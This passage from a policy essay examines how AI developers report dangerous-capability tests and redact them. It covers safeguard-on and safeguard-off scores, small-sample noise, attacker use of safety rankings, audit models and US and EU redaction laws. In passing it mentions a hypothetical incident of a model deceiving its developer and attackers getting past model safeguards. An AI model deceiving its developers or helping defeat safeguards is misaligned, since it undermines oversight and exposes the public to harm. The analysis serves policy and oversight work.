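That difference in versions also matters for o3. OpenAI had its models pick one correct answer to each virology question, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio later required them to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have hidden a real improvement. OpenAI did disclose its format, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out.

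None of the three reports met the other seven criteria. The table lists the most important of these criteria together with the omissions in the virology results.

| Missing information | Reports that lacked it | Could it help an attacker? | What the developer could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human scores on the virology test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | No, they were already public | The scores |
| Margin of uncertainty on the virology test | o3 and Claude 4 | No | The interval and the number of runs |
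| Results that would have changed the conclusion | All three | Very unlikely | A list of such results, fixed before testing |
| A sample question and answer | All three | Yes, if printed in full | A redacted sample |
| Full account of how testers drew out the model's best performance | All three | Possibly | The general approach, with the rest shown to an outsider who publishes an attestation |

Security is a plausible excuse for only the last two omissions, and the graders suggest it, not the companies. The graders also suggest that developers may have kept their elicitation methods private for commercial reasons, or worried that models would train on a published question. Publishing one redacted question would do little damage on either count. It would be especially useful for a private test such as the 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge in the Claude 4 report, because readers could not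 tell whether answering them required facts or plans.

### Nine developers in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more companies in less depth. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine developers through June 3, 2026, and gave it to seven experts. For risk assessment, the experts gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed.

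Unlike STREAM grades, these grades cover how well a company tests its models and whether outsiders take part, as well as what the company reports. The experts chose how much weight to give each item. The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on public documents, so it admits it has difficulty telling poor disclosure from poor practice. A company that publishes nothing may have tested its model thoroughly in private or not at all. A buyer has little reason to treat the two cases differently, because it can't rely on undisclosed testing. But a regulator that can demand documents should find out whether the company tested its model.

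Graders can also disagree about what a document contains. A late 2025 sheet from the Future of Life Institute lists human baselines among the details Google DeepMind reported about its chemical and biological testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Reed and colleagues found none. The two groups may have read different versions of the report. The sheet also provides a starting point for measuring changes in disclosure. Meta's document on Llama 4 mentioned tests for help with chemical and biological weapons but gave no rating, scope or method, while its 2026 report on Muse Spark gives all three.

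The next table shows what the institute recorded in 2026 for the five companies with something to compare. Each developer defines its own risk levels, so OpenAI's "High" and Meta's "high" do not mean the same thing.

| Developer and model | Stated conclusion on chemical and biological risk | Testing with safeguards removed or reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Below the threshold for novel weapons, and hard to be confident about known ones | Yes |
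| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | High, but below Critical | Yes, by outside researchers |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Below the warning level for its first threshold | None recorded |
| Meta, Muse Spark | High before safeguards, moderate or lower after them | Yes |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | No level assigned | Yes |

No company reported a trial with people for its model in the index. Anthropic had run such trials on Claude Opus 4.6 but not on 4.7, so even a customer comparing the two models would have this evidence only for the older one.

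Outside testing is also hard to compare. Two developers may both say that independent experts examined their models, even if one group had a week with the public product and the other had months with the weights. Charnock and colleagues proposed their three access levels partly because evaluators, companies and policymakers had no common way to describe such differences. A developer could state the level in its report without revealing anything the evaluators saw.

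### Scores with safeguards on and off

Tests with safeguards off measure what a model can do, while tests with safeguards on measure how much of that ability users can access. Suppose one developer turns refusals off and its model scores 62%. A rival leaves them on, and its model declines a quarter of the questions and answers 68% of the rest correctly. If refusals count as wrong answers, the rival reports 51%. Readers who see only the scores would conclude that the second model knows less, even though it may know more.

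A reader who also had the refusal rate could divide 51% by 0.75 and recover the 68%. The result would still be an estimate, because a model may refuse the hardest or most dangerous questions more often than the others. The reliable solution is to test both versions, as *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) recommends.

They tried a rough form of this on four models from 2024. They estimated the models' knowledge with WMDP's multiple-choice chemistry questions, which the models almost never refused. To measure refusals, they had a model rewrite the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a filter judged unsafe.

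| Model | Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions | Share of unsafe requests it answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | About 45% | 10–15% |

Comparing only knowledge makes o1 and GPT-4o look equally worrying, and comparing only refusals makes o1 look as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro. Anyone who stole o1's weights or got past its safeguards would have a more knowledgeable model than Gemini 1.5 Pro, so OpenAI had more reason to invest in protecting it. GPT-4o needed better refusals first. With 39 requests, the difference between 10% and 15% is about two answers. These models are long out of date, but the method would work on current ones.

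Two systems' scores may not be comparable even if both were tested with safeguards off. Bowen and colleagues found that companies used terms such as "low-refusal" and "without guardrails" without defining them, and some of Meta's supposedly unguarded models still refused requests. They propose that a model should count as unguarded only if it complies with every request it is able to fulfil. A developer could show how close it came to this standard by publishing the percentage of test questions its unguarded version declined.

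The two kinds of score also suit different readers. A reviewer judging the worst case needs the result with safeguards off, and so does anyone considering releasing the weights, because users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model. A firm that buys access through the developer's servers will mostly use the model with safeguards on, so it needs to know how often those safeguards fail and how often the model refuses harmless requests.

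### Differences that may be noise

Suppose two developers use the same test under the same conditions, and one model scores 62% and the other 68%. If the test has 48 questions, the second model got about three more right. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far it would typically vary by chance, is:

*√(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 48 + 0.68 × 0.32 ÷ 48) ≈ 0.097, or 9.7 percentage points*

The gap of 6 points is about 0.6 standard errors. If the models were equally able, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear in more than half of such comparisons. With 1,000 questions, the same percentages would be 2.8 standard errors apart, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. A reader who does not know the number of questions cannot tell these cases apart and may mistake chance variation for a real difference. A 6-point gap would need nearly 500 questions to reach the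 usual standard of statistical significance.

The formula treats the two sets of answers as independent. When both models take the same test, developers can make the comparison more precise by publishing a numbered list of which questions each model got right, without the questions themselves. In the best case for the second model, it got everything right that the first did, plus three more. Even then, the models differ on only three questions, and all three would favor the same model by chance one time in four, as often as three coin tosses all match.

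Repeated runs do not solve the problem, because they add no new questions. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which assesses a coding model under Meta's risk framework, pools repeated runs for its chemical and biological tests and warns that each test has a different number of questions. It also notes that performance varied somewhat with the model's standing instructions and available tools. Two developers who chose different instructions or tools could get scores a few points apart from identical models.

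A small test can miss a real increase in dangerous ability as easily as it can suggest a false one. A developer might report that its new model scored "no higher than" the old one on a 48-question test and leave its safeguards unchanged. On a test of that size, the 95% interval around a 6-point gain runs from a loss of 13 points to a gain of 25, and the interval around no gain is about as wide. The developer's result would therefore not rule out a large increase in ability, because the test was too small to detect one.

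### The botulinum toxin of 2013

Sometimes the withheld detail is both hazardous and essential to the comparison. In October 2013 scientists at the California Department of Public Health reported in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* that they had found a new type of botulinum toxin, the first in about 40 years. Existing antitoxins did not seem to neutralise it. After consulting US government agencies, the scientists and the journal published the finding without the toxin's genetic sequence, which they meant to withhold until a treatment existed.

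Withholding the sequence was defensible on the evidence available at the time. The sequence was a small, well-defined item, it might have helped someone make a poison that doctors could not treat, and the rest of the work could be published without it. But other scientists would normally have used the sequence to check that the toxin was new by comparing it with the known types.

In 2015 scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who had examined the strain reported that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. The discoverers had overstated both the novelty of the toxin and the danger that justified the secrecy. Until then, for well over a year, hospitals and the officials who stock antitoxin had reason to think their supplies might fail against the toxin.

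The journal had reason to withhold the sequence in 2013, because nobody knew then that a treatment was available. It would have been better, though, to send the sequence and samples to several specialist laboratories at the outset and have each publish whether it agreed that the toxin was new. AI developers face the same problem when they withhold the evidence for a high risk rating because the rating is high. If the test was faulty, the people who could have spotted the fault never see the evidence, because the mistaken rating keeps it secret.

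### What a ranking tells an attacker

A table that helps buyers compare the safety of models also shows attackers which one is least safe. The Frontier Model Forum's warning about especially vulnerable models applies to those that are good at producing harmful information and have inadequate safeguards. Bowen and colleagues came close to identifying such a model with a chart showing that GPT-4o had high accuracy and the weakest refusals of the four models.

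How much such a table helps attackers depends on how easily they could make their own. Suppose four of five models would answer a certain dangerous request 2% of the time and the fifth would answer it 10% of the time. An attacker who picks a model at random gets an answer 3.6% of the time on average, and one who uses the table to pick the weakest model gets an answer 10% of the time. But an attacker who tries all five models once each gets at least one answer about 17% of the time. The table matters more if each attempt risks a ban or a report to the police, because it lets the attacker make fewer attempts. It also matters more to novices, who may be unable to rank the models themselves because they can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

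The Forum would still name a model if the results offer no insight that could significantly increase biological risk, or if the model is already publicly available. It accepts that naming a public model may add to the hazard but thinks outside security experts need the chance to reduce it. Nearly everything a buyer could buy is publicly available, so the Forum's caution mainly affects unreleased models and the details of particular weaknesses.

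Evaluators can publish results without naming the systems they tested. In 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute published findings on four leading models without identifying them. The findings showed the public what such models could do and how well their safeguards held, but did not help anyone choose between them. Bowen and colleagues suggest that when detailed results are too sensitive to publish, companies should give them to government institutes, which would write public summaries.

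The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, assesses specialised software for biological research by its potential for misuse. Many of these tools are free to download, so no company can ban a suspicious user. The names of the riskiest tools would be the most useful part of such an index to an attacker. A legislator mainly needs to know how many tools fall into the top risk band and how many of those anyone can obtain, so the names can go privately to governments and the tools' makers.

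For general-purpose models, the best public table would probably list each model's abilities but give less detail about safeguards. It could show only whether each product met a common minimum standard under a fixed amount of attack. Buyers would learn which products to avoid, though not which of two passing products had stronger safeguards. Developers whose products failed could have a short period to fix them before the results were published, so that attackers would not get a list of failures before then.

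### Software flaws and security audits

Buyers of ordinary software already compare the severity of security flaws they cannot inspect. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an international association of security teams, rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. Version 3.1 calculates the base score from the answers to eight multiple-choice questions. The answers below describe a flaw that lets a stranger take complete control of a program over the internet.

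| Question | Answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attacker be? | Anywhere on the network | 0.85 |
| Does the attack need special conditions? | No | 0.77 |
| Does the attacker need an account? | No | 0.85 |
| Does a user have to do something? | No | 0.85 |
| Does the harm spread to systems under separate control? | No | None, but the answer decides which formula applies |
| How much secrecy does the victim lose? | High | 0.56 |
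| How much can the attacker alter? | High | 0.56 |
| How much can the attacker shut down? | High | 0.56 |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Combined loss = 1 − (1 − 0.56)³ = 0.915
2. Impact = 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.87
3. Ease of attack = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89
4. Score = 5.87 + 3.89 = 9.76, which the system rounds up to 9.8

If the attacker first needed an ordinary account, the weight for that question would fall from 0.85 to 0.62 and the score would fall to 8.8. Anyone can repeat the arithmetic because the answers normally appear with the score in a standard notation. The answers don't reveal where the faulty line of code is or how to exploit it.

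Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores can be compared because everyone uses the same questions and weights. The scores measure how severe a flaw is, not how likely anyone is to attack it, and two analysts may answer the same question differently. Attackers can also use a high score, such as 9.8, to choose targets, especially as the public entry usually names the product. To limit this risk, software companies try to have a fix ready when they publish. AI developers can similarly strengthen a safeguard before publishing, but they cannot quickly remove an ability from a model.

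An AI version could record how skilled a user would need to be, whether the model's weights are public, how long the safeguards resisted expert attack and, in broad terms, which stage of a harmful project the model helps with. It would be difficult to decide how much each answer should count. Nobody has enough data on real attacks to say whether weak safeguards matter twice or ten times as much as a gain in knowledge. Until someone does, publishing the answers separately would be more honest than combining them into one number.

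Security audits offer a second model, with two versions of the same findings. Under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, an independent accountant can examine how a company protects its customers' data and issue a SOC 2 report. The fullest kind, called Type 2, covers a period of months and describes the company's systems and controls, the auditor's tests of each control, and the results, including any failures. These details could help an intruder and mean little to a reader who does not know the system, so the company gives the report only to customers and others with a good reason to read it, usually under a confidentiality agreement.

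A SOC 3 report is the public version of a SOC 2 report. It contains the auditor's opinion, a statement by management and a brief description of the system, but leaves out the individual tests and their results. A small customer can read the opinion on the company's website, while a bank can ask for the SOC 2 report and check whether the controls it cares about failed.

Unlike a developer's summary of its own tests, a SOC 3 report carries the name of an auditor that works to professional standards and can lose its licence. But the company pays the auditor and decides which systems the audit will cover. Although the audit must include security, the company can leave out other subjects, such as privacy, so two SOC 3 reports may cover different subjects.

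Several AI companies have SOC 2 reports, which cover matters such as who can access customer data. Buyers should not treat these reports as evidence about weapons risk. A developer could pass without a single exception and still sell a model that gives competent advice on weapons, because the auditor is not asked to examine that.

### What buyers of AI receive today

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give the firms that build on them enough information to understand the model's abilities and limits. The Model Documentation Form in the EU's code of practice lists the items in a standard order, so two suppliers' forms are easy to compare. The firms learn which tasks the model is meant for, which uses the developer forbids, how to integrate it, what kinds of input and output it handles and how long they can be, and roughly what data went into its training.

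The list does not include the results of dangerous-capability tests. Those go in a separate report to the AI Office, and the developer must publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce the most serious risks. A firm building a laboratory assistant can therefore learn from the form how much text the model accepts, but not how often its biological safeguards fail.

In December 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies that buy large language models to obtain, at a minimum, the supplier's acceptable-use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users and a way for users to report problems. The memorandum carries out a presidential order on political neutrality in AI, so it mainly addresses whether a model's answers are truthful and unbiased. An agency could satisfy it with a system card that contained no usable information about weapons or cyberattacks.

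Buyers also get some independent comparisons. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, compared Z.ai's claims about GLM-5.2 with its own results. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model with public weights when it came out, but that its overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. A buyer who had read only Z.ai's claim could easily have missed that it covered coding rather than general ability. CAISI's decision to stop publishing its research therefore hurts buyers as well as scientists.

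Even a buyer with all these documents may not know whether the tested model is the one on sale. The Future of Life Institute checks for this, and found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta released the versions that had gone through the final round of safety tests. Google DeepMind changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final round, though it described the changes. Buyers then add their own instructions, tools and data, any of which may weaken a safeguard that held in the developer's tests. Few buyers have the expertise to repeat those tests, and a developer would be unwise to send the test questions to every customer who asked.

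A large customer can use its contract to get some of the missing information, such as the number of questions behind each score, the state of the safeguards during the test, and the exact version tested. It can also require the supplier to report a failed safeguard or changed risk rating within a set number of days, much as companies already require notice of data breaches. Smaller customers have to accept the supplier's standard terms, so they will get this information only if regulators require it or larger customers persuade suppliers to publish it.

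## Who may decide to withhold, and how overuse is caught

Small customers who can't negotiate for missing information depend on regulators to require it. But the rules that make AI developers publish risk information also let them remove some of it. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all let the developer make the first decision about what to remove. They differ in who else reads the removed text, who can object to a removal, and what penalties a dishonest removal could bring.

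### California's Senate Bill 53

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts extra duties on "large" developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million. The text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), allows developers to redact the documents they publish under the act where necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law.

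A developer that redacts text must keep the original for five years and describe the character and justification of the redaction in the published version "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". This exception is sensible, since naming the subject of a passage can create an attention hazard. But the developer decides when the exception applies, so a developer with a poor reason for a redaction can also claim to be unable to explain it.

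The act does not define "necessary", but a developer that removes a whole page to hide one dangerous sentence has removed more than was necessary. The act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information from a model if the public can find much the same information from a source other than another such model. This is a rough version of the marginal-uplift test. The redaction clause has no equivalent, so a developer could cite public safety to cut a widely published fact, even though the act would not treat the model's disclosure of the same fact as a catastrophic risk.

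Omission is a bigger gap because the act requires only summaries of a large developer's risk assessments and their results, and writing a thin summary doesn't count as redaction. The developer in the invented evaluation has to explain why if it blacks out the human baseline, but if it never mentions the baseline, it has nothing to mark, justify or keep.

The act's ban on false statements partly closes this gap. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, and a large one may not mislead the public about whether it follows its own safety framework. A summary that gives a reassuring average and leaves out one alarming run might well break this rule. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. To show that the exemption doesn't apply, the state would need evidence of what the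 developer knew.

Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, although smaller ones have the same duty to explain their redactions. The clause covers failing to publish a compliant document, and a report with an unjustified redaction is presumably not compliant. Destroying the unredacted text too early does not clearly fit any of the listed violations, although that text would be the best evidence that a redaction was unjustified.

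California fully exempts three kinds of records from its Public Records Act: incident reports, assessments of risks from a developer's internal use of its models, and reports from employees. The state constitution requires the Legislature to justify such limits, so the law creating the exemptions includes a finding that releasing these records could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

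In return, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the governor an anonymised summary of incidents every year, starting on January 1, 2027. Anonymity will be difficult with so few developers. If the summary described a single incident in which a model deceived its developer, anyone who followed the news might guess the company. The office may therefore report little more than totals. The summaries also don't have to include the number of redactions, so anyone who wants to know how often developers cite each ground will have to count the redactions in the published reports.

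The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a developer agreed to confidentiality terms for government tests, for instance under the unpublished US testing framework, those terms could keep the results out of its California report.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended version, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's redaction clause almost word for word. Its requirements for the safety framework are slightly stricter than California's, because a large developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each required subject. The "in detail" requirement gives the state a better argument against a vague framework, but it does not apply to the summaries of test results.

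New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to carry out the act. The office can write rules and may consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would promote safety and transparency. It might use this power to ask for unredacted reports, but the act does not mention them, and a developer could dispute the office's authority to do so.

Illinois goes further than both by requiring independent audits of frontier developers. It was the first state to do so when its governor signed Senate Bill 315 on July 6, 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, each large developer must hire an auditor every year from January 1, 2028, and let the auditor read the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes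 under the act.

The auditor must have access to technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer may require the auditor to read the material on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

The Daily Herald reports that lawmakers clarified the auditors' qualifications, the content of the audits and the protocols for protecting proprietary information after Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others raised concerns. A developer has good reason to stop an auditor from leaving with its training methods. But an auditor without notes will struggle to tell whether the developer has withheld something from this year's report that it disclosed last year.

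The audit has to cover the whole section of the act that contains the redaction rules, so an auditor who finds that a developer has made unnecessary redactions or explained them badly should report it, at least if the breach is material. California and New York have no one in this role.

The developer then receives the audit report, publishes it with "appropriate redactions" and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Even if those officials request the report, the act entitles them only to a redacted version. A developer could therefore redact an auditor's criticism of another redaction. It would need a legal ground to redact the criticism, and an auditor can usually criticise a redaction without repeating anything dangerous. But officials who see only the redacted version cannot tell whether the ground is genuine. Anthropic's voluntary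 rules, by contrast, allow outside reviewers to publish their own comments.

The act exempts any unredacted copies of the audit report that the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters seem to have expected that officials might sometimes obtain the full report. Illinois could solve the problem by having the auditor send the full report directly to the Attorney General.

A future federal standard could also weaken the redaction rules in Illinois. The act treats a developer as compliant to the extent that it meets a federal standard the state has designated. The act requires that standard to include equivalent audits and incident reporting, but not equivalent redaction rules.

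### The European code

The EU's code of practice gives the regulator far more information than the American states do, but gives the public somewhat less. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires developers that sign it to give the EU's AI Office their full model report by the time they put the model on the market. They may redact only what national security law requires, so trade secrecy is not a valid reason to redact. If the AI Office believes a developer is acting in good faith, it may accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one.

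The public gets at most a summary, from which the developer may remove material to keep its safeguards effective or to protect sensitive commercial information. The code does not require the developer to mark or explain what it removed. The developer also does not have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies as at least as safe as a suitable reference model. European readers may therefore not know that anything is missing, although officials do.

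The code also requires a developer that updates its model report to include a dated log of what changed and why. The regulator would have learned from such a log why OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating, if the code's reporting rules had applied to that change. The log is part of the report to the AI Office, so the developer may leave it out of the public summary.

Developers choose whether to sign the code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signatories can use it to show that they comply with the relevant articles of the EU's AI Act, but they lose this benefit for any chapter they opt out of. Fines under the AI Act can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

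| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who routinely reads the unredacted text? | Nobody outside the company | Nobody outside the company | The auditor | The AI Office |
| Must the developer explain redactions to the public? | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | Same as California | Same as California | No |
| How long must it keep the records? | 5 years for redacted text | 5 years for redacted text | 5 years for redacted text, and for the audit report, as long as a model is in use plus 5 years | At least 10 years after release for records of tests and safeguards |
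| Who can take action over a redaction? | The Attorney General | The Attorney General | The Attorney General | The AI Office |
| What is the largest penalty? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |
| Does the state report on incidents each year? | From 2027 | From 2028 | From 2029 | The code does not provide for this |
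| Are employees who report a violation protected? | Yes | The act has no such section | Yes | The code lists non-retaliation as an example of good practice |

None of these systems gives a citizen, scientist or customer a right to challenge a redaction. New York and Illinois expressly say that their acts create no right for private parties to sue. A researcher who suspects that a redaction is unjustified can write to the Attorney General, who is not required to act.

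### Worst-case scenarios at chemical plants

Since the 1990s, Americans have argued about how much to tell people about dangers at nearby chemical plants. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act led the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to require risk management plans from companies that held large amounts of hazardous chemicals. The first plans were due in June 1999. Companies had to model a worst-case release, including how far the chemical might spread and how many people lived within that distance.

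The EPA had intended to post the plans online so that residents could learn about the risks and press companies to reduce them. The FBI and others objected that a searchable national database would let a terrorist rank plants by the number of possible victims. The agency agreed not to post the worst-case scenarios, but anyone could still have requested them under the Freedom of Information Act and posted them.

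Congress closed that route in August 1999. A new law temporarily exempted the scenarios from freedom-of-information requests and required the government to weigh the risk of terrorism against the benefits of public access before writing lasting rules. Under the rules issued a year later, people who show identification can read paper copies in federal reading rooms and take notes, but they can't make copies. They can see the scenarios for plants that could affect the area where they live or work, plus up to 10 others a month. The law also required companies to explain their scenarios to the public, in most cases at a meeting, and left them free to publish the scenarios.

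This arrangement serves a worried neighbor but not someone who wants a national list of targets. At 10 plans a month, one person would need a century to read the plans for all of the program's roughly 12,000 plants. The same limit would stop a journalist from comparing plants across the country. The law provided separate access for qualified researchers, but they could not pass on the restricted information.

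Public access to the rest of each plan has been less stable. The 1999 law did not restrict it, but the EPA took this information off the internet after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Advocacy groups obtained it through freedom-of-information requests and posted it online. In 2024 the agency made it searchable online again and issued a rule that let people within six miles of a plant request safety information from the company. Under a new administration in 2025, the agency removed the online tool and said it would reconsider the rule. The restrictions on the worst-case scenarios outlasted these changes because they rested on a law and formal regulations, whereas officials could change a website at will.

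The restriction's effects are difficult to measure. Reading-room sign-in sheets don't count people who would have looked up a plant at home but never made the trip. A better estimate would compare reading-room visits with visits to the online tool while it was running, allowing for the different information each offered. The absence of terrorist attacks proves as little about the security benefit here as it would for the milk supply. Despite the restriction, an attacker could find a large plant near a city on a map and estimate the nearby population from census figures. The restriction probably made it harder to compare thousands of plants but gave little protection to any one conspicuous plant.

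Chemical companies could not easily use security as an excuse to hide a plant's worst-case scenario, because they had to file it with the EPA and the government decided how much the public could see. In the three American states, the AI developer decides what to remove and keeps the only complete copy. The EU's arrangement is closer to the one for chemical plants, but it has no equivalent of the reading room, where a resident with a particular stake in the risk can see more than everyone else.

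### Security as a pretext

The main objection to any security exemption is that it can hide facts that are merely embarrassing or bad for business. An outsider cannot disprove a claim of danger without seeing the evidence, which is withheld because of that claim.

The best-known American example began in 1948, when a B-29 bomber carrying secret equipment crashed in Georgia, killing nine men. The widows of three civilian engineers sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused, citing national security, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. After the Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, the engineers' families found that it described an engine fire and missing heat shields but contained almost nothing about the secret equipment.

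The families tried to reopen the case, but a federal appeals court turned them down in 2005, partly because the original secrecy claim could also have referred to the workings of the aircraft. With the full document available, the two sides still disagreed about whether that claim had been honest.

AI developers have less need to invent a security reason, because the state laws also let them withhold trade secrets. A disappointing test result might appear in the same paragraph as a trade secret, such as how the company trained the model. The developer could remove the whole paragraph and give a truthful reason. Under a strict reading of "necessary", it should remove only the secret and publish the result. But someone has to read the original to see that the two could be separated.

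Supporters of redaction reply that overuse is detectable if developers mark their cuts, keep the originals and let auditors read them. Outsiders could notice from the marks and stated reasons that a developer cites public safety unusually often, or that its cuts become longer after a poor result. Such patterns justify an inquiry but can't show that any particular cut was dishonest.

An original is useful only if someone with authority asks for it. Federal freedom-of-information law offers a better procedure. When an agency withholds records, the requester can sue, the court can make the agency list what it withheld and explain why, and a judge can read the disputed pages in private. The state AI laws require a similar explanation but do not let a member of the public take the dispute to court. California's Attorney General could seek the original in an investigation or lawsuit, but would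 first need grounds for suspicion.

Auditors can check redactions routinely, without waiting for a suspicion, and a random sample may be enough to find unjustified ones. If four of a report's 40 redactions are unjustified, a random sample of 10 has a 70% chance of including at least one of the four, and a sample of 20 has a 95% chance. This assumes that the auditor can recognise an unjustified redaction, which for a biological passage requires a specialist. If a report has only a handful of redactions, as Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 did, the auditor can read them all.

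Employees may be the best source, because they already know what a missing passage contains. According to AGORA's text, the California act protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to report a violation to the Attorney General. A developer may not forbid such reports by contract or punish the people who make them. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. A lawyer or press officer who edits the public version may not qualify for this protection, although they could know best why the company made a cut. Other California law may still protect them.

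Detection will not deter a company if the penalty is too small. Suppose a dishonest redaction saves a developer $20 million in sales, and the chance that anyone discovers it is 10%. With a maximum fine of $1 million, the expected cost is $100,000, and the developer would still profit even if discovery were certain. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum EU fine would raise the expected cost to $30 million at the same chance of discovery. These figures leave out reputational damage, which might matter more than the fine, and they assume the maximum fine, though a court could impose much less. The state laws don't specify whether several bad redactions in one report count as one violation or several.

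The states could make dishonest redactions easier to discover with little risk to security. Their attorneys general could check a random sample of redactions each year under the same confidentiality rules that Illinois allows for auditors. State law could also require developers to publish a hash of each unredacted report, to expose any later tampering.

When the five years are over, a developer may destroy the redacted text, even if the danger that justified the redaction passed long before. It would be better for the states to make the developer review each redaction at that point and either publish the passage or give the Attorney General a current reason for keeping it secret.
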